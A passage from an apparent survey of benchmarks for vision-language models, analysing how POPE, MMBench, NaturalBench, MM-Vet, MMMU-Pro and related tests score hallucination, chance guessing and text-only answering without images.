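Adversarial sampling relies on statistics about the whole dataset rather than on the picture itself. *What Makes “Good” Distractors for Object Hallucination Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models?* (2025) proposes a harder test, HOPE, which uses CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image. Some of HOPE's questions are about the absent objects that CLIP scores as most likely for that particular picture. Others pair real objects with false descriptions. Together, these changes lowered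 the precision of various models by 9% to 23%. However, an absent object with a high CLIP score may be in the picture after all and only missing from the labels.

### The results from 2023

The table gives the original results for random and adversarial sampling. Results for popular sampling fell between these for nearly every figure. Li and colleagues did not report false-alarm rates, but these follow from their other numbers. Half the questions are about absent objects, so the false-alarm rate is twice the yes rate, minus recall.

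| Model | F1, random | F1, adversarial | Yes rate, random | Yes rate, adversarial | False alarms, random | False alarms, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiModal-GPT | 66.7 | 66.7 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| mPLUG-Owl | 68.1 | 66.8 | 96.2% | 98.7% | 92.9% | 98.0% |
| LLaVA | 68.7 | 67.0 | 95.4% | 99.1% | 90.9% | 98.3% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 78.9 | 71.4 | 54.8% | 66.7% | 27.0% | 50.1% |
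| InstructBLIP | 89.3 | 78.5 | 55.2% | 69.0% | 16.5% | 44.6% |

These models are long out of date, but the results still show how POPE's scoring works. Li and colleagues chose F1 as their main measure. A model that always answers "yes" has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, so its F1 is 66.7%. A model that always answers "no" never correctly confirms an object, so its recall and F1 are both 0. Both models ignore the picture and have an accuracy of 50%. More generally, a model that says "yes" with probability p regardless of the picture has an expected F1 of about 2p / (1 + 2p), which is 50% for coin flips.

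A model that never confirms an absent object can get the same F1 as one that confirms everything, which is awkward for a test of hallucination. If the first model confirms only half of the objects that are present, its precision is 100% and its recall is 50%, so its F1 is 66.7%, the same as the second model's.

Three of the five models scored between 66.7 and 68.7 in every setting, at or just above the score for always answering "yes". Li and colleagues describe these models as over-confident. Their scores are almost no evidence of what they could see, and LLaVA's lead over mPLUG-Owl is not worth interpreting.

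MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP gave more balanced answers, and their results support the sampling idea well. InstructBLIP wrongly said yes to 16.5% of the absent objects with random sampling and 44.6% with adversarial sampling. Both tests used the same 500 images and differed only in the choice of absent objects. Its F1 fell by only 11 points because that score also depends on the present objects, which it still recognised.

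The original POPE paper incorrectly describes precision and recall as the shares of "yes" and "no" questions, respectively, that a model answers correctly, although its reported numbers follow the usual definitions. By the paper's description, LLaVA would have answered 99.8% of the "no" questions correctly, but it actually answered 9% of them correctly in the random setting and under 2% in the adversarial one.

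The questions about present objects, where the correct answer is "yes", should have been identical in all three settings, so changes in a model's recall give a rough idea of the noise. MiniGPT-4's recall varied slightly (82.7%, 82.4% and 83.3%), most likely because of some randomness in how it wrote its answers. Differences of less than a point between two models are therefore not very reliable.

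By 2024, a model could miss present objects more often than it reported absent ones. For LLaVA-1.5, Xing and colleagues give an F1 score of 81.3 and accuracy of 83.3% with random sampling, and 77.6 and 79.0% with adversarial sampling. These scores imply that the model missed about 27% of the objects that were present, and wrongly confirmed about 6% of the absent ones with random sampling and 15% with adversarial sampling. The first LLaVA, by contrast, hardly ever missed an object but said yes to nearly every absent one.

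### Is POPE stable?

Li and colleagues' main argument for POPE over CHAIR was that its scores change less when the prompt is reworded. They gave LLaVA four wordings of the POPE question, including "Does the image contain a …?" and "Can you see a … in the image?", and four wordings of the request for a caption. F1 on POPE ranged from 66.67 to 68.65 (standard deviation 0.78), while CHAIR-I ranged from 10.5 to 18.8 (standard deviation 3.22).

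The comparison shows little because LLaVA was a poor choice of model. It answered "yes" to 95% of the questions in the original wording, and one of the other wordings gave an F1 of exactly 66.67, the score for always answering "yes". A model that always answers "yes" would have had a standard deviation of zero across the wordings. InstructBLIP or MiniGPT-4 would have made a better test, since their answers depended on the question and could therefore change with its wording.

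Yan and colleagues later tested POPE on 20 versions of nine models. When they repeated the test with another random seed, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.9996. When they reworded the questions to switch every correct answer between "yes" and "no", the correlation fell to 0.36. Qwen-VL-7B's accuracy dropped from 79% to 50%, and it said "yes" to only 2% of the reversed questions.

Yan and colleagues attribute the drop to models' preference for one of the two answers. That fits Qwen-VL, but reversed questions are also harder to understand, and a model can see that there is no dog and still misread a negation. The test was also harder on POPE than on the caption benchmarks, whose requests were only rephrased with synonyms. Even so, the caption benchmarks reached correlations of just 0.53 and 0.55. POPE's results are very repeatable when the questions stay the same. Neither study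 shows how stable they are for a range of models under harmless rewording, which is what Li and colleagues set out to demonstrate.

### Agreement with captions

A model might say "yes" or "no" out of habit, regardless of what it recognises in the picture. To check this, Li and colleagues compared POPE answers with captions from InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4, the two models with reasonably balanced answers.

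| | InstructBLIP | MiniGPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Objects the model denied in POPE | 1,303 | 1,445 |
| Of these, mentioned in its captions | 0 | 5 |
| Objects mentioned in its captions | 664 | 1,034 |
| Of these, confirmed in POPE | 664 | 961 |

This is better evidence than the stability test. The models hardly ever mentioned an object and then denied it. For MiniGPT-4, 73 of the objects it mentioned got no "yes", but only 5 of those are counted as denied. Perhaps the other 68 replies contained neither "yes" nor "no", which Li and colleagues say can happen, but they don't explain the gap.

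The check covers only two models and has two other weaknesses. InstructBLIP's captions in the CHAIR experiment were about eight words long, and captions that short omit most objects, whether or not the model would deny them. More importantly, the check leaves out the absent objects that a model wrongly confirms, which matter most for hallucination. The table doesn't show whether InstructBLIP would have mentioned those objects without being asked. It confirmed 44.6% of the absent objects in the adversarial questions, but only about 2.5% of the objects it mentioned in captions were not in the image. These percentages have different denominators and are not directly comparable, but they suggest that a model can confirm many objects it would never have mentioned.

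Yan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between POPE's automatic scores and people's judgements of the same replies, the highest of the seven benchmarks they compared. The remaining disagreement came largely from models that gave the right "yes" or "no" but added an explanation that contradicted the picture. POPE doesn't mark these explanations.

### Agreement with other tasks

If POPE measures something broad about vision, models that score well on it should also be good at answering open questions about images. Li and colleagues compared three models on A-OKVQA, whose questions require everyday knowledge, and GQA, whose questions require reasoning about a scene. They used ChatGPT to help match the free-text answers to the answer key. The POPE results are F1 scores under random sampling, using images from the same datasets.

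| | POPE, A-OKVQA images | A-OKVQA questions | POPE, GQA images | GQA questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 87.2 | 59.7 | 85.3 | 62.1 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 72.5 | 38.7 | 67.1 | 42.2 |
| LLaVA | 66.6 | 50.5 | 66.6 | 47.6 |

InstructBLIP scored highest on POPE, A-OKVQA and GQA, but it had trained on A-OKVQA. MiniGPT-4 beat LLaVA on POPE but scored 12 points lower on A-OKVQA and 5 points lower on GQA. Li and colleagues suggest that this reflects the training data. MiniGPT-4's instruction data consisted only of image captions, while LLaVA's included complex questions. They conclude that a model that hallucinates less doesn't always answer questions better, and that both abilities need testing.

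LLaVA's tendency to answer "yes" probably matters as well. It did so for 99% of these POPE questions, which kept its score near 66.7 regardless of what the images showed. On open questions, where "yes" is rarely a useful reply, its answers could reflect more of what it had learned. Someone who used POPE to choose between the two models for real questions about photographs would have chosen the wrong one.

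For captions, BLEU-1, which measures overlap with human captions, put the three models in the same order as POPE, but two similar scores, METEOR and ROUGE-L, put MiniGPT-4 ahead of InstructBLIP. These comparisons cover only three models, too few to establish how well POPE predicts anything else.

### Images without human labels

POPE requires a list of the objects in each picture, but people don't have to label them. Li and colleagues used SEEM, a program that divides an image into regions and names them, to build versions of POPE for A-OKVQA and GQA, and a second version for COCO. Testing on these datasets has since become part of the usual procedure. Xing and colleagues used all three with three kinds of sampling, for a total of 27,000 questions, or 3,000 for each combination of dataset and sampling method.

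On COCO, InstructBLIP, MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA ranked in the same order with SEEM labels as with human annotations, but their scores were mostly lower. In the adversarial setting, MiniGPT-4's F1 fell from 71.4 to 62.7 and InstructBLIP's from 78.5 to 72.0. InstructBLIP's false-alarm rate, calculated as before, rose from 45% to 71%.

Li and colleagues attribute the lower scores to SEEM's finer distinctions between objects, which make the questions harder. The scores may also be lower because SEEM overlooks some objects. A model that correctly confirms an overlooked object is counted as hallucinating, and adversarial sampling makes such cases more likely because it asks about objects that are likely in such a scene. Li and colleagues acknowledge that SEEM's labels may differ from people's. Automatic labeling makes POPE easy to extend, but scores from human and automatic labels shouldn't be ranked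 together.

BLIP, a smaller and older model fine-tuned to answer questions about images, scored higher on the new versions than all three instruction-tuned models. On A-OKVQA images in the adversarial setting, its F1 was 83.6, compared with 73.8 for InstructBLIP.

### H-POPE and attributes

A model can recognise that a fence is in a picture but get its colour wrong. *H-POPE* (Pham and Schott, 2024) extends the method from objects to their colour, material and shape. Each image comes with two questions about whether an object is present and four about the attributes of an object that is, such as "Is the fence black in the image?" The images come from COCO and the attribute labels from a separate dataset, LSA. Pham and Schott chose these three attributes because an object usually has only one value for each, so a red object can safely be counted as not blue.

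Researchers applied POPE's three sampling rules to attributes and added a fourth, which takes a wrong attribute from another object in the same picture. For example, if a green tree stands behind a road sign, the question is whether the sign is green. A model that detects green but doesn't link it to the tree is likely to answer yes.

InstructBLIP, mPLUG-Owl and a later version of LLaVA answered questions about 926 to 994 images under each sampling rule. The table shows accuracy and the share of "yes" answers under random sampling.

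| Model | Accuracy, objects | Accuracy, attributes | Yes rate, objects | Yes rate, attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 85.8% | 72.2% | 55% | 37% |
| LLaVA | 80.9% | 66.6% | 62% | 51% |
| mPLUG-Owl | 53.8% | 57.2% | 93% | 45% |

InstructBLIP and LLaVA were about 14 points worse on attributes than on objects. mPLUG-Owl was slightly better on attributes, but it did little better than guessing on either. It answered "yes" to 93% of the object questions and 45% of the attribute questions, so even a strong tendency to say "yes" to POPE's questions may not carry over to other yes-or-no questions.

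In Pham and Schott's results, only InstructBLIP was least accurate with borrowed attributes, though they call this the hardest setting for all three models. InstructBLIP got 67.5% right with borrowed attributes and 70.0% with wrong attributes that often occur with the object. LLaVA did slightly worse with the often co-occurring attributes (67.9%) than with the borrowed ones (68.3%), and mPLUG-Owl did worst with randomly sampled ones. Models do attach attributes to the wrong objects, but the evidence that this is their main weakness is weak.

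Some mistakes on attributes also have more to do with words than with vision. In one example, the model said that a fence was made of metal. When asked whether it was iron, the model said no, because it was metal. This counts as wrong under the answer key, although the model may have seen the fence correctly and only failed to treat iron as a kind of metal.

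## How do other suites ask and mark their questions?

A model can easily guess the right answer to yes-or-no questions like those in POPE and MME. Other suites make guessing less effective or let the model answer in its own words, but each approach has its own problems.

### Multiple choice with rotated options

*MMBench* (Liu, Duan and colleagues, 2023) contains 3,217 multiple-choice questions, each with two to four options, covering 20 abilities. One question is "How many apples are there in the image?", with the options 4, 3, 2 and 1. Under the benchmark's CircularEval rule, the model gets this question four times, and the options move along one place each time so that the right answer appears once under each letter. The model earns the point only if it is right all four times.

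With four options and independent guesses, this rule lowers the chance of guessing right from 25% to (1/4)⁴ = 1/256, or about 0.4%. Guessing succeeds more often with fewer options, 3.7% of the time with three and 25% with two. The rule becomes very strict with many options, so *MangaUB* (2024), a benchmark on understanding manga with up to seven options per question, adds a milder score based on the model's most frequent answer across the rotations.

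The 0.4% figure holds only if the guesses are independent. A model that always picks A scores zero, as intended, since Liu and colleagues had noticed that models tend to prefer certain letters. But a model could ignore the picture, choose "4" every time because four apples seems a likely number, and pass all four rotations whenever 4 was the correct answer. CircularEval therefore stops models from gaining by favouring a position, but they can still benefit from a good language prior.

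The rule lowered some models' scores sharply. OpenFlamingo v2 fell from 36.7% with a single pass to 2.6% with all rotations, and GPT-4V fell from 85.1% to 74.3%. If GPT-4V's mistakes had been scattered at random over four passes, it would have scored about 52%, so most of its mistakes fell on the same questions. GPT-4V and Qwen-VL-Max led InternLM-XComposer2 by about a point on a single pass, but InternLM-XComposer2 came first with rotations, at 79.1%. Refusals account for a little of GPT-4V's lower score with rotations, because a single refusal loses the whole question. Liu and colleagues estimate that GPT-4V would have gained about two points if it had answered every refused question correctly.

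SEED-Bench also uses multiple choice but differs mainly in its size, with about 19,000 questions on images and video. Fu and colleagues count 24,000 in its successor, SEED-Bench-2. In *A Survey on Benchmarks of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2024) present the larger size as a remedy for the unstable statistics of small benchmarks. For a model with 70% accuracy, the standard error is about 0.3 points with 19,000 questions and 0.8 with MMBench's 3,217. However, adding questions does not lower the score a model can expect from guessing.

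### Pairing images as well as questions

The two questions behind MME's accuracy+ share an image but differ in wording, and the wording can give the answer away. *NaturalBench* (2024) cites the MME question "Is there a black giraffe in the image?", which anyone who knows giraffes can answer without looking. NaturalBench instead combines two questions with two images, so that each question has a different answer for each image:

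| | Image 1 | Image 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | yes | no |
| Question 2 | no | yes |

One of its questions is "Are the two people looking in the same direction?" Each group pairs two questions with two images, and some groups use two answer options instead of yes and no. The benchmark reports three scores besides ordinary accuracy. Question accuracy requires the right answer to one question for both images, image accuracy requires right answers to both questions about one image, and group accuracy requires all four answers to be right. Random guessing scores 25% on question accuracy, 25% on image accuracy and 1/16, or about 6.3%, on group accuracy.

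A model that ignores the images can score at most 1/16 on group accuracy. Suppose it answers "yes" to question 1 with probability p. The correct answer is "yes" for one image and "no" for the other, so it gets both right with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4. The same limit applies to question 2, so the chance of getting all four answers right is at most 1/16. If the model always gives the same answer to the same question, its group accuracy is zero.

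Image accuracy offers less protection against answers that ignore the image. A model that always answers "yes" to question 1 and "no" to question 2 gets both questions right for image 1 and both wrong for image 2, so it scores 50%. Accuracy+ in MME has the same weakness, and MME has no second image for which the same answers would be wrong.

| | Single answers | Groups of four |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 97.5% | 92.1% |
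| OpenAI o3 | 86.1% | 55.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 47.3% |
| GPT-4o | 81.6% | 39.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 68.9% | 14.8% |

The newest models in these results date from 2025. The gap between o3 and humans is 11 points on single answers and 37 points on groups. A model with 86.1% accuracy and randomly scattered mistakes would get 55% of the groups right, so the larger gap on groups doesn't mean o3 was especially inconsistent. LLaVA-1.5 got fewer groups right than the roughly 23% expected from randomly scattered mistakes, because it often repeated an answer for both images.

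To see how much such habits matter, *NaturalBench* also compared the probabilities that a model assigned to the two possible answers. For each group, the researchers moved the cut-off between the answers until the model gave each answer twice. GPT-4o's group accuracy then rose from 40.5% to 75.6%. Some of this gain comes from knowing that each answer is correct twice, which raises the chance of guessing a whole group correctly from one in sixteen to one in six. The rest suggests that GPT-4o often rated an answer as more likely for the image where it was correct, but not by enough to overcome its bias towards one answer. This correction requires the whole group, so it can't be applied to a question about a single photograph.

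*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) introduced a simpler design, MMVP, with 150 pairs of images and one question per pair, such as "Is the dog facing left or right?" A model must answer correctly for both images, so guessing scores 25%. All the models tested except GPT-4V and Gemini scored below that. They did badly because the researchers chose pairs that CLIP, the image encoder in many open models, represents almost identically, although another encoder, DINOv2, represents them quite differently. A language model that receives nearly the same visual tokens for both images will tend to give the same answer for both, which always fails the pair.

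The same paper then replaced part of LLaVA's CLIP input with DINOv2 input. Scores on MMVP, which tests perception of visual details, improved until DINOv2 made up about three quarters of the mixture, but scores on a separate test of instruction following fell. MMVP alone would not have shown this decline.

*HallusionBench* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) usually pairs an image with an edited version of it. The suite has 1,129 yes-or-no questions about 165 original and 181 edited images. For one item, the researchers swapped Delaware and Arizona on a map, and GPT-4V still placed Delaware farthest north. Question-pair accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly for every version of the image, and figure accuracy is the share of images for which it answers every question correctly.

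The groups vary in size, so there is no single chance level. Guessing gets a group right 25% of the time if it has two versions and 12.5% if it has three. The suite has 455 groups, and if all of them have two or three versions, guessing should score about 19%. Guan and colleagues tested random answers, which scored 15.6% for question pairs and 18.2% for figures. When GPT-4 marked the answers, only GPT-4V (28.8%) and Claude 3 (21.8%) beat the random result on question pairs. LLaVA-1.5 matched random answers on overall accuracy but got only 10.6% of the pairs right, because it answered "yes" far too often.

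Some HallusionBench questions also come without an image, and an uncertain answer to these counts as correct. This rewards a model for recognising that it lacks evidence, but an uncertain answer to a question with an image still counts as wrong.

Low scores on these three suites don't show how often models typically err, because ordinary photographs are probably easier. NaturalBench uses photographs that CLIP and another model, BLIP-2, had matched with the wrong captions. MMVP uses photographs that CLIP confuses, and people edited many of HallusionBench's images to mislead.

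### Free answers marked by a language model

*MM-Vet* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) contains 218 questions about 200 images, with answers of any length. One picture shows three children at a board, and the question is "What will the girl on the right write on the board?" The model has to find the girl, read what she has written so far and work out the result. Other questions require the model to explain jokes.

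GPT-4 marks the answers without seeing the images. It receives the question, a reference answer, the model's answer and seven worked examples, and returns a mark from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The final score is the average mark as a percentage. Five of the worked examples use an equation whose solutions are −1 and −5. The answer "x = 3" gets 0, "x = −1" gets 0.5, and an answer with both solutions gets 1.

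The answer "x = −5 or 5" gets 0.5, the same as "x = −5" alone, so the false extra solution does not lower the score. Under the instructions, the score depends only on whether the elements of the reference answer are present. By the same logic, a shopping list with every correct item and an invented one could receive full marks.

GPT-4's marks vary slightly even at its most predictable setting, so Yu and colleagues had it mark everything five times. The total scores varied by 0.1 to 0.6 points. The choice of marker matters much more. Yu and colleagues compared several markers' scores with human scores on 138 questions that have objective answers, and measured the average difference per question on a scale from 0 to 1.

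| Marker | Average difference from human marks |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.042 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.137 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.144 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.178 |
| Keyword matching | 0.273 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 0.316 |

GPT-4 was clearly the best of these markers, but the check used answers from only one system, which itself ran on GPT-4, and only questions with objective answers. It provides little evidence about how well GPT-4 marks explanations of jokes, which are the main reason for using a language model as a marker.

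Judging also costs money, since five rounds of marking take 1,090 calls to a paid model for every model tested. Scores stay comparable only if everyone uses the same version of the judge. *MM-Vet v2* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) still used the GPT-4 version from June 2023. It has 517 questions, some with a series of images. In one single-image question, the model must count the feet of some animals. GPT-4V answered 14 instead of 10 because it included a rabbit's reflection in a mirror.

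Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 71.8 on MM-Vet v2 and GPT-4o scored 71.0, each with a spread of 0.2 that covers only variation in marking. A different selection of 517 questions could easily move either score by a point or two, so the results don't establish which model is better.

### Questions that require expert knowledge

The questions in *MMMU* (2023) come from college exams, quizzes and textbooks in 30 subjects. One asks the model to label the five stages of a bacteriophage infection in a figure. A model can get this question wrong because it misreads the figure, doesn't know the stages or confuses their order. It can also answer correctly from knowledge of biology alone, as a text-only model did.

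*MMMU* labels some of its error cases with more than one cause, such as perception and reasoning. *CMMMU* (2024), a similar benchmark in Chinese, attributes 26% of GPT-4V's mistakes to perception, 26% to reasoning, 22% to missing knowledge and 5% to failures to extract the answer from the reply. About three quarters of the mistakes therefore had a main cause other than misreading the image, so an improvement on such a test may have little to do with vision.

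In *MMMU-Pro*, Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) made MMMU harder in three steps. They first gave the questions to four text-only models, ten times each, and removed those that at least three models usually answered correctly. They then increased the options from four to as many as ten, and a further check left 1,730 questions. Finally, they made a second version of every question as a screenshot or photograph of a screen, with no separate text.

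Adding answer options lowered GPT-4o's score from 64.7% to 54.0%. Part of that drop comes from fewer lucky guesses, since random answers earned 24.9% with the original options and 12.8% with the larger set. As a share of the distance from chance to a perfect score, GPT-4o fell from 53% to 47%. Yue and colleagues say the extra options force models to engage more deeply with the content, but this can't be inferred from scores alone.

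With screenshots, GPT-4o's score fell further, to 49.7%, while VILA-1.5-40B's fell from 35.9% to 14.1%, close to guessing. The screenshots resemble some real requests more closely, because people do photograph worksheets and expect the model to find the question. They also add another possible cause of low scores, which already had several.

Researchers still use MMMU-Pro. In 2026, Lee and colleagues tested an adapted GLM-5.2 that scored slightly higher than the best ten-option result from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 55.0%. Yue and colleagues did not test people on MMMU-Pro, but estimated human scores of 73% to 85% from the original MMMU.

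### Extracting the answer from a reply

A model may reply to a multiple-choice question with "B", "The answer is (B)" or a paragraph that never mentions a letter. Evaluation toolkits have to match each reply to an option. VLMEvalKit, the toolkit that Liu and colleagues used for MMBench, first looks for a letter by pattern matching. If it finds none, it sends the question, the options and the reply to GPT-4, which picks the option closest in meaning or returns "Z" if none fits.

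The second step raised VisualGLM's accuracy by 23.2 points and GPT-4V's by 3.6. On a sample of about 420 replies that pattern matching could not handle, GPT-4 picked the same option as human volunteers 91.5% of the time. GPT-4's errors matter little when a model nearly always replies with a letter, but they could matter for VisualGLM, which replied with a letter only 65% of the time.

Extraction and rotation can each reverse a ranking, as two models on MMBench's development set show:

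| Marking rule | MiniCPM-V | Qwen-VL-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| One pass, pattern matching only | 70.9% | 64.5% |
| One pass, with GPT-4 extraction | 75.4% | 79.5% |
| All rotations, with GPT-4 extraction | 64.8% | 62.9% |

The fairest marking rule depends on what the score is meant to measure. GPT-4 extraction is better for measuring perception, because a model that describes the right option has understood the picture. But it also hides a model's failure to choose an option as instructed. MME's strict rule about how a reply must begin can instead penalise a model that understood the picture but worded its reply differently. A model can also follow the format without understanding the picture. OpenFlamingo v2 gave a recognisable letter more than 99% of the time and still scored close to chance.

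### The wording of the prompt

Scores depend on the text around the question, even when answers are extracted reliably. In *Promptception*, Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan (2025) tested ten models with 61 prompts on three multiple-choice benchmarks, including the four-option version of MMMU-Pro. Some prompts changed accuracy by as much as 15%. Extraction errors probably didn't cause these changes, because the extracted letter matched a human reading in over 99% of the replies they checked. Repeated runs of the open models on one benchmark varied by less than 0.3 points.

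With the plainest prompt, "Answer with the option letter from the given choices directly," Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 58.3% on MMMU-Pro and GPT-4o scored 53.5%. When the results were averaged across the prompts, excluding the highest and lowest tenth, GPT-4o was slightly ahead, with 57.8% to 57.0%. On MMStar, a set of 1,500 questions chosen to require the image, the small model InternVL2.5-1B scored 50.0% with the plainest prompt but averaged 43.6% across the prompts.

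Some of these differences come from whether a model reasons before it answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on MMMU-Pro rose from 42.7% to 55.0% when Yue and colleagues had it reason step by step, but LLaVA-OneVision-72B lost 17 points in art and design. Yue and colleagues report each model's score with the better of the two prompts, which is reasonable for measuring what a model can do at its best but less informative about what a user will get from an ordinary request.

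Open models' scores varied less across prompts than those of GPT-4o and Gemini, but open models did worse with long or complicated prompts. Ismithdeen and colleagues attribute the greater sensitivity of GPT-4o and Gemini to more thorough training in following instructions. Results from one of the 61 prompts support this explanation. When instructed to act as a careless student who overlooks visual details and makes frequent mistakes, GPT-4o and Gemini lost about half of their usual accuracy. The scoring treated those replies as errors even though the models had followed the instruction.

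## How much of a score can a model earn without the image?

Text-only accuracy is the share of a visual benchmark's questions that a model answers correctly when researchers withhold the images. Leading models from 2025 kept more than half of their usual score without images on some well-known benchmarks, but on others models do no better than guessing. How serious the problem looks depends on the questions, the answer format and how researchers adjust for lucky guesses.

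### From early visual question answering to MMStar

Researchers noticed the problem years before models could follow instructions. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (Singla, Garg and colleagues, 2026) traces it to VQA, an early dataset of questions about images. In 2017, Goyal and colleagues showed that models trained on VQA often got the answer from the question alone. They built VQA v2, which pairs a question with two similar images that have different answers. A year later, Agrawal and colleagues made different answers common in the training and test questions, which exposed how heavily models relied on the usual answer.

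Pairing images did not stop models from answering some questions without seeing the picture. A model can correctly answer "white" to the VQA v2 question "What color is the toilet?" without the image. DatologyAI's *DatBench* gives this example and two others. General knowledge is enough to say how many stages a mosquito's development has, and arithmetic is enough to count how often the digit 2 appears in the numbers from 1 to 30.

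In 2024, Chen and colleagues left out questions that models could answer without the image when they built MMStar. They also proposed two measures that apply to any benchmark:

visual gain = S_v − S_wv

leakage = max(0, S_wv − S_t)

S_v is a model's score with the images, S_wv is its score without them, and S_t is the score of the text-only language model it was built from. If these are 60%, 42% and 30%, the visual gain (S_v − S_wv) is 18 points and the leakage (S_wv − S_t) is 12 points. The reasoning behind the leakage measure is that if a model without images outscores its own language model, it must have learned something relevant during multimodal training. It may have seen the test questions themselves, or it may just have become better at multiple choice.

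Nobody outside the company can calculate leakage for a closed model whose original language model is unavailable. Leakage also excludes questions that the original language model could already answer. Lee and colleagues adapted GLM-5.2 by training only a connector, which left the language model unchanged, so leakage was zero by design. The system still kept about three quarters of its MMMU-Pro score without images, and its visual gain was only 14.5 points.

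### Answers about images that are not there

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on three general benchmarks (MMMU-Pro, Video-MMMU and Video-MME) and three medical or biological ones (VQA-RAD on radiology, MicroVQA on microscopy and MedXpertQA-MM on medical exams). Each model answered the questions with the images and then without them. The prompts stayed the same, so they still included the instruction to answer from the image and didn't mention that it was missing. On average, the models' accuracy without images was 70–80% of their accuracy with them. The averages for single benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%.

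The models also rarely objected that there was no image. Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions about pictures and sent them without the pictures. All the frontier models they tested confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. When the prompt also told the models to base their statements on the visual evidence, most described such details 90–100% of the time. When asked to identify the tissue on a missing slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. Asadi and colleagues call this a mirage and distinguish it from a hallucination, in which a model adds false details to a picture it has received. If a user's photo of a shelf failed to upload, a model could still give a plausible list of groceries.

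The team trained a language model with 3 billion parameters and no image encoder on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the X-rays removed. On test questions it had not seen, it beat all the frontier models in the comparison and scored more than 10% higher than radiologists on average. The comparison is uneven because the small model had trained on questions from the same source. Still, the result shows that ReXVQA's wording contains enough patterns for a model to earn a winning score without the images, so a high score is weak evidence that a model can read X-rays. The frontier models may not have relied on these patterns for their own scores.

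GPT-5.1 was less accurate on all three benchmarks in this comparison when it was told that the image was missing and asked for a best guess than when the image was silently left out. Within MMMU-Pro, silently leaving out the image gave better results in 23 of 30 subjects, and asking for a guess did so in 5. Asadi and colleagues think that a model which assumes an image is present draws on hidden patterns in the benchmark that it does not use when guessing openly. But the comparison covers one model, which was also told to give a reason for its choice when asked to guess. Ismithdeen and colleagues found that wording alone can change accuracy by as much as 15%, so the different wording may explain the drop. Either way, benchmark makers who look for guessable questions by asking a model to guess will probably miss some.

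### Correcting for chance

The ratio in *Mirage* doesn't correct for guessing, which matters a great deal for closed questions. Suppose a model gets 96% of yes-or-no questions right with the images and guesses at random without them. It still gets 50% right, so the ratio is 50/96, or 52%, although the model has learned nothing from the text.

Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, subtract the chance level c from both scores:

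corrected ratio = (accuracy without images − c) / (accuracy with images − c)

For multiple choice, c is the average of one divided by the number of options, and for free-form answers it is zero. In the example above, the corrected ratio is 0. The correction can change how benchmarks compare. For a small Qwen model, the raw ratios were almost the same on BLINK, a test of visual perception (0.83), and the multiple-choice part of MathVerse, a test of mathematics with diagrams (0.85), but the corrected ratios were 0.27 and 0.66.

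*Mirage* gives enough detail to apply the same correction to three of its models on three of its benchmarks. MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM have five options per question (c = 20%), and the version of MMMU-Pro that Asadi and colleagues describe has four (c = 25%).

| Benchmark | Model | Without images | With images | Raw ratio | Corrected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% | 57% |
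| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 71% | 57% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.2% | 68.8% | 47% | 25% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 52% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 75% | 64% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% | 31% |
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% | 45% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 73% | 57% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 55% | 35% |

The correction lowers the average from 63% to 47%. That is still high for tests meant to measure vision, and every model did clearly better than chance without the images. But the corrected figures suggest that text accounts for about half, rather than three quarters, of what these models achieve beyond guessing.

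The table also contradicts one of the paper's main claims, that in every case models scored more points without images than they gained when images were added. If that were true, every raw ratio would be above 50%, but Gemini 3 Pro's ratios on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM are below 50%. On all three benchmarks, Gemini 3 Pro scored highest of the three models with images and lowest without them, so its lead did not come from better guessing. It may have refused to answer more often without an image, which would also lower its text-only score.

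The lack of a correction for guessing probably inflates VQA-RAD's ratio the most. Asadi and colleagues used 430 of its yes-or-no questions. If a model got 70% of them right with the X-rays and about 50% by guessing without them, its raw ratio would be 71%.

### B-Clean and the price of filtering

Asadi and colleagues propose a procedure called B-Clean to make the comparison between models fairer:

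1. Run every model in the comparison without images and note which questions it gets right.
2. Remove every question that at least one of the models got right.
3. If the benchmark has training data, optionally train a text-only model on it and remove the questions that this model gets right too.
4. Test all the models, with images, on what is left.

They applied it without the optional step to GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. It removed about three quarters of the questions in each benchmark, leaving 240 of 1,042 in MicroVQA, 514 of 2,000 in MedXpertQA-MM and 428 of 1,730 in MMMU-Pro.

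| | MicroVQA | MedXpertQA-MM | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 65.5% → 41.1% | 76.0% → 67.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% → 22.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% → 23.2% | 77.8% → 52.3% | 81.0% → 72.8% |

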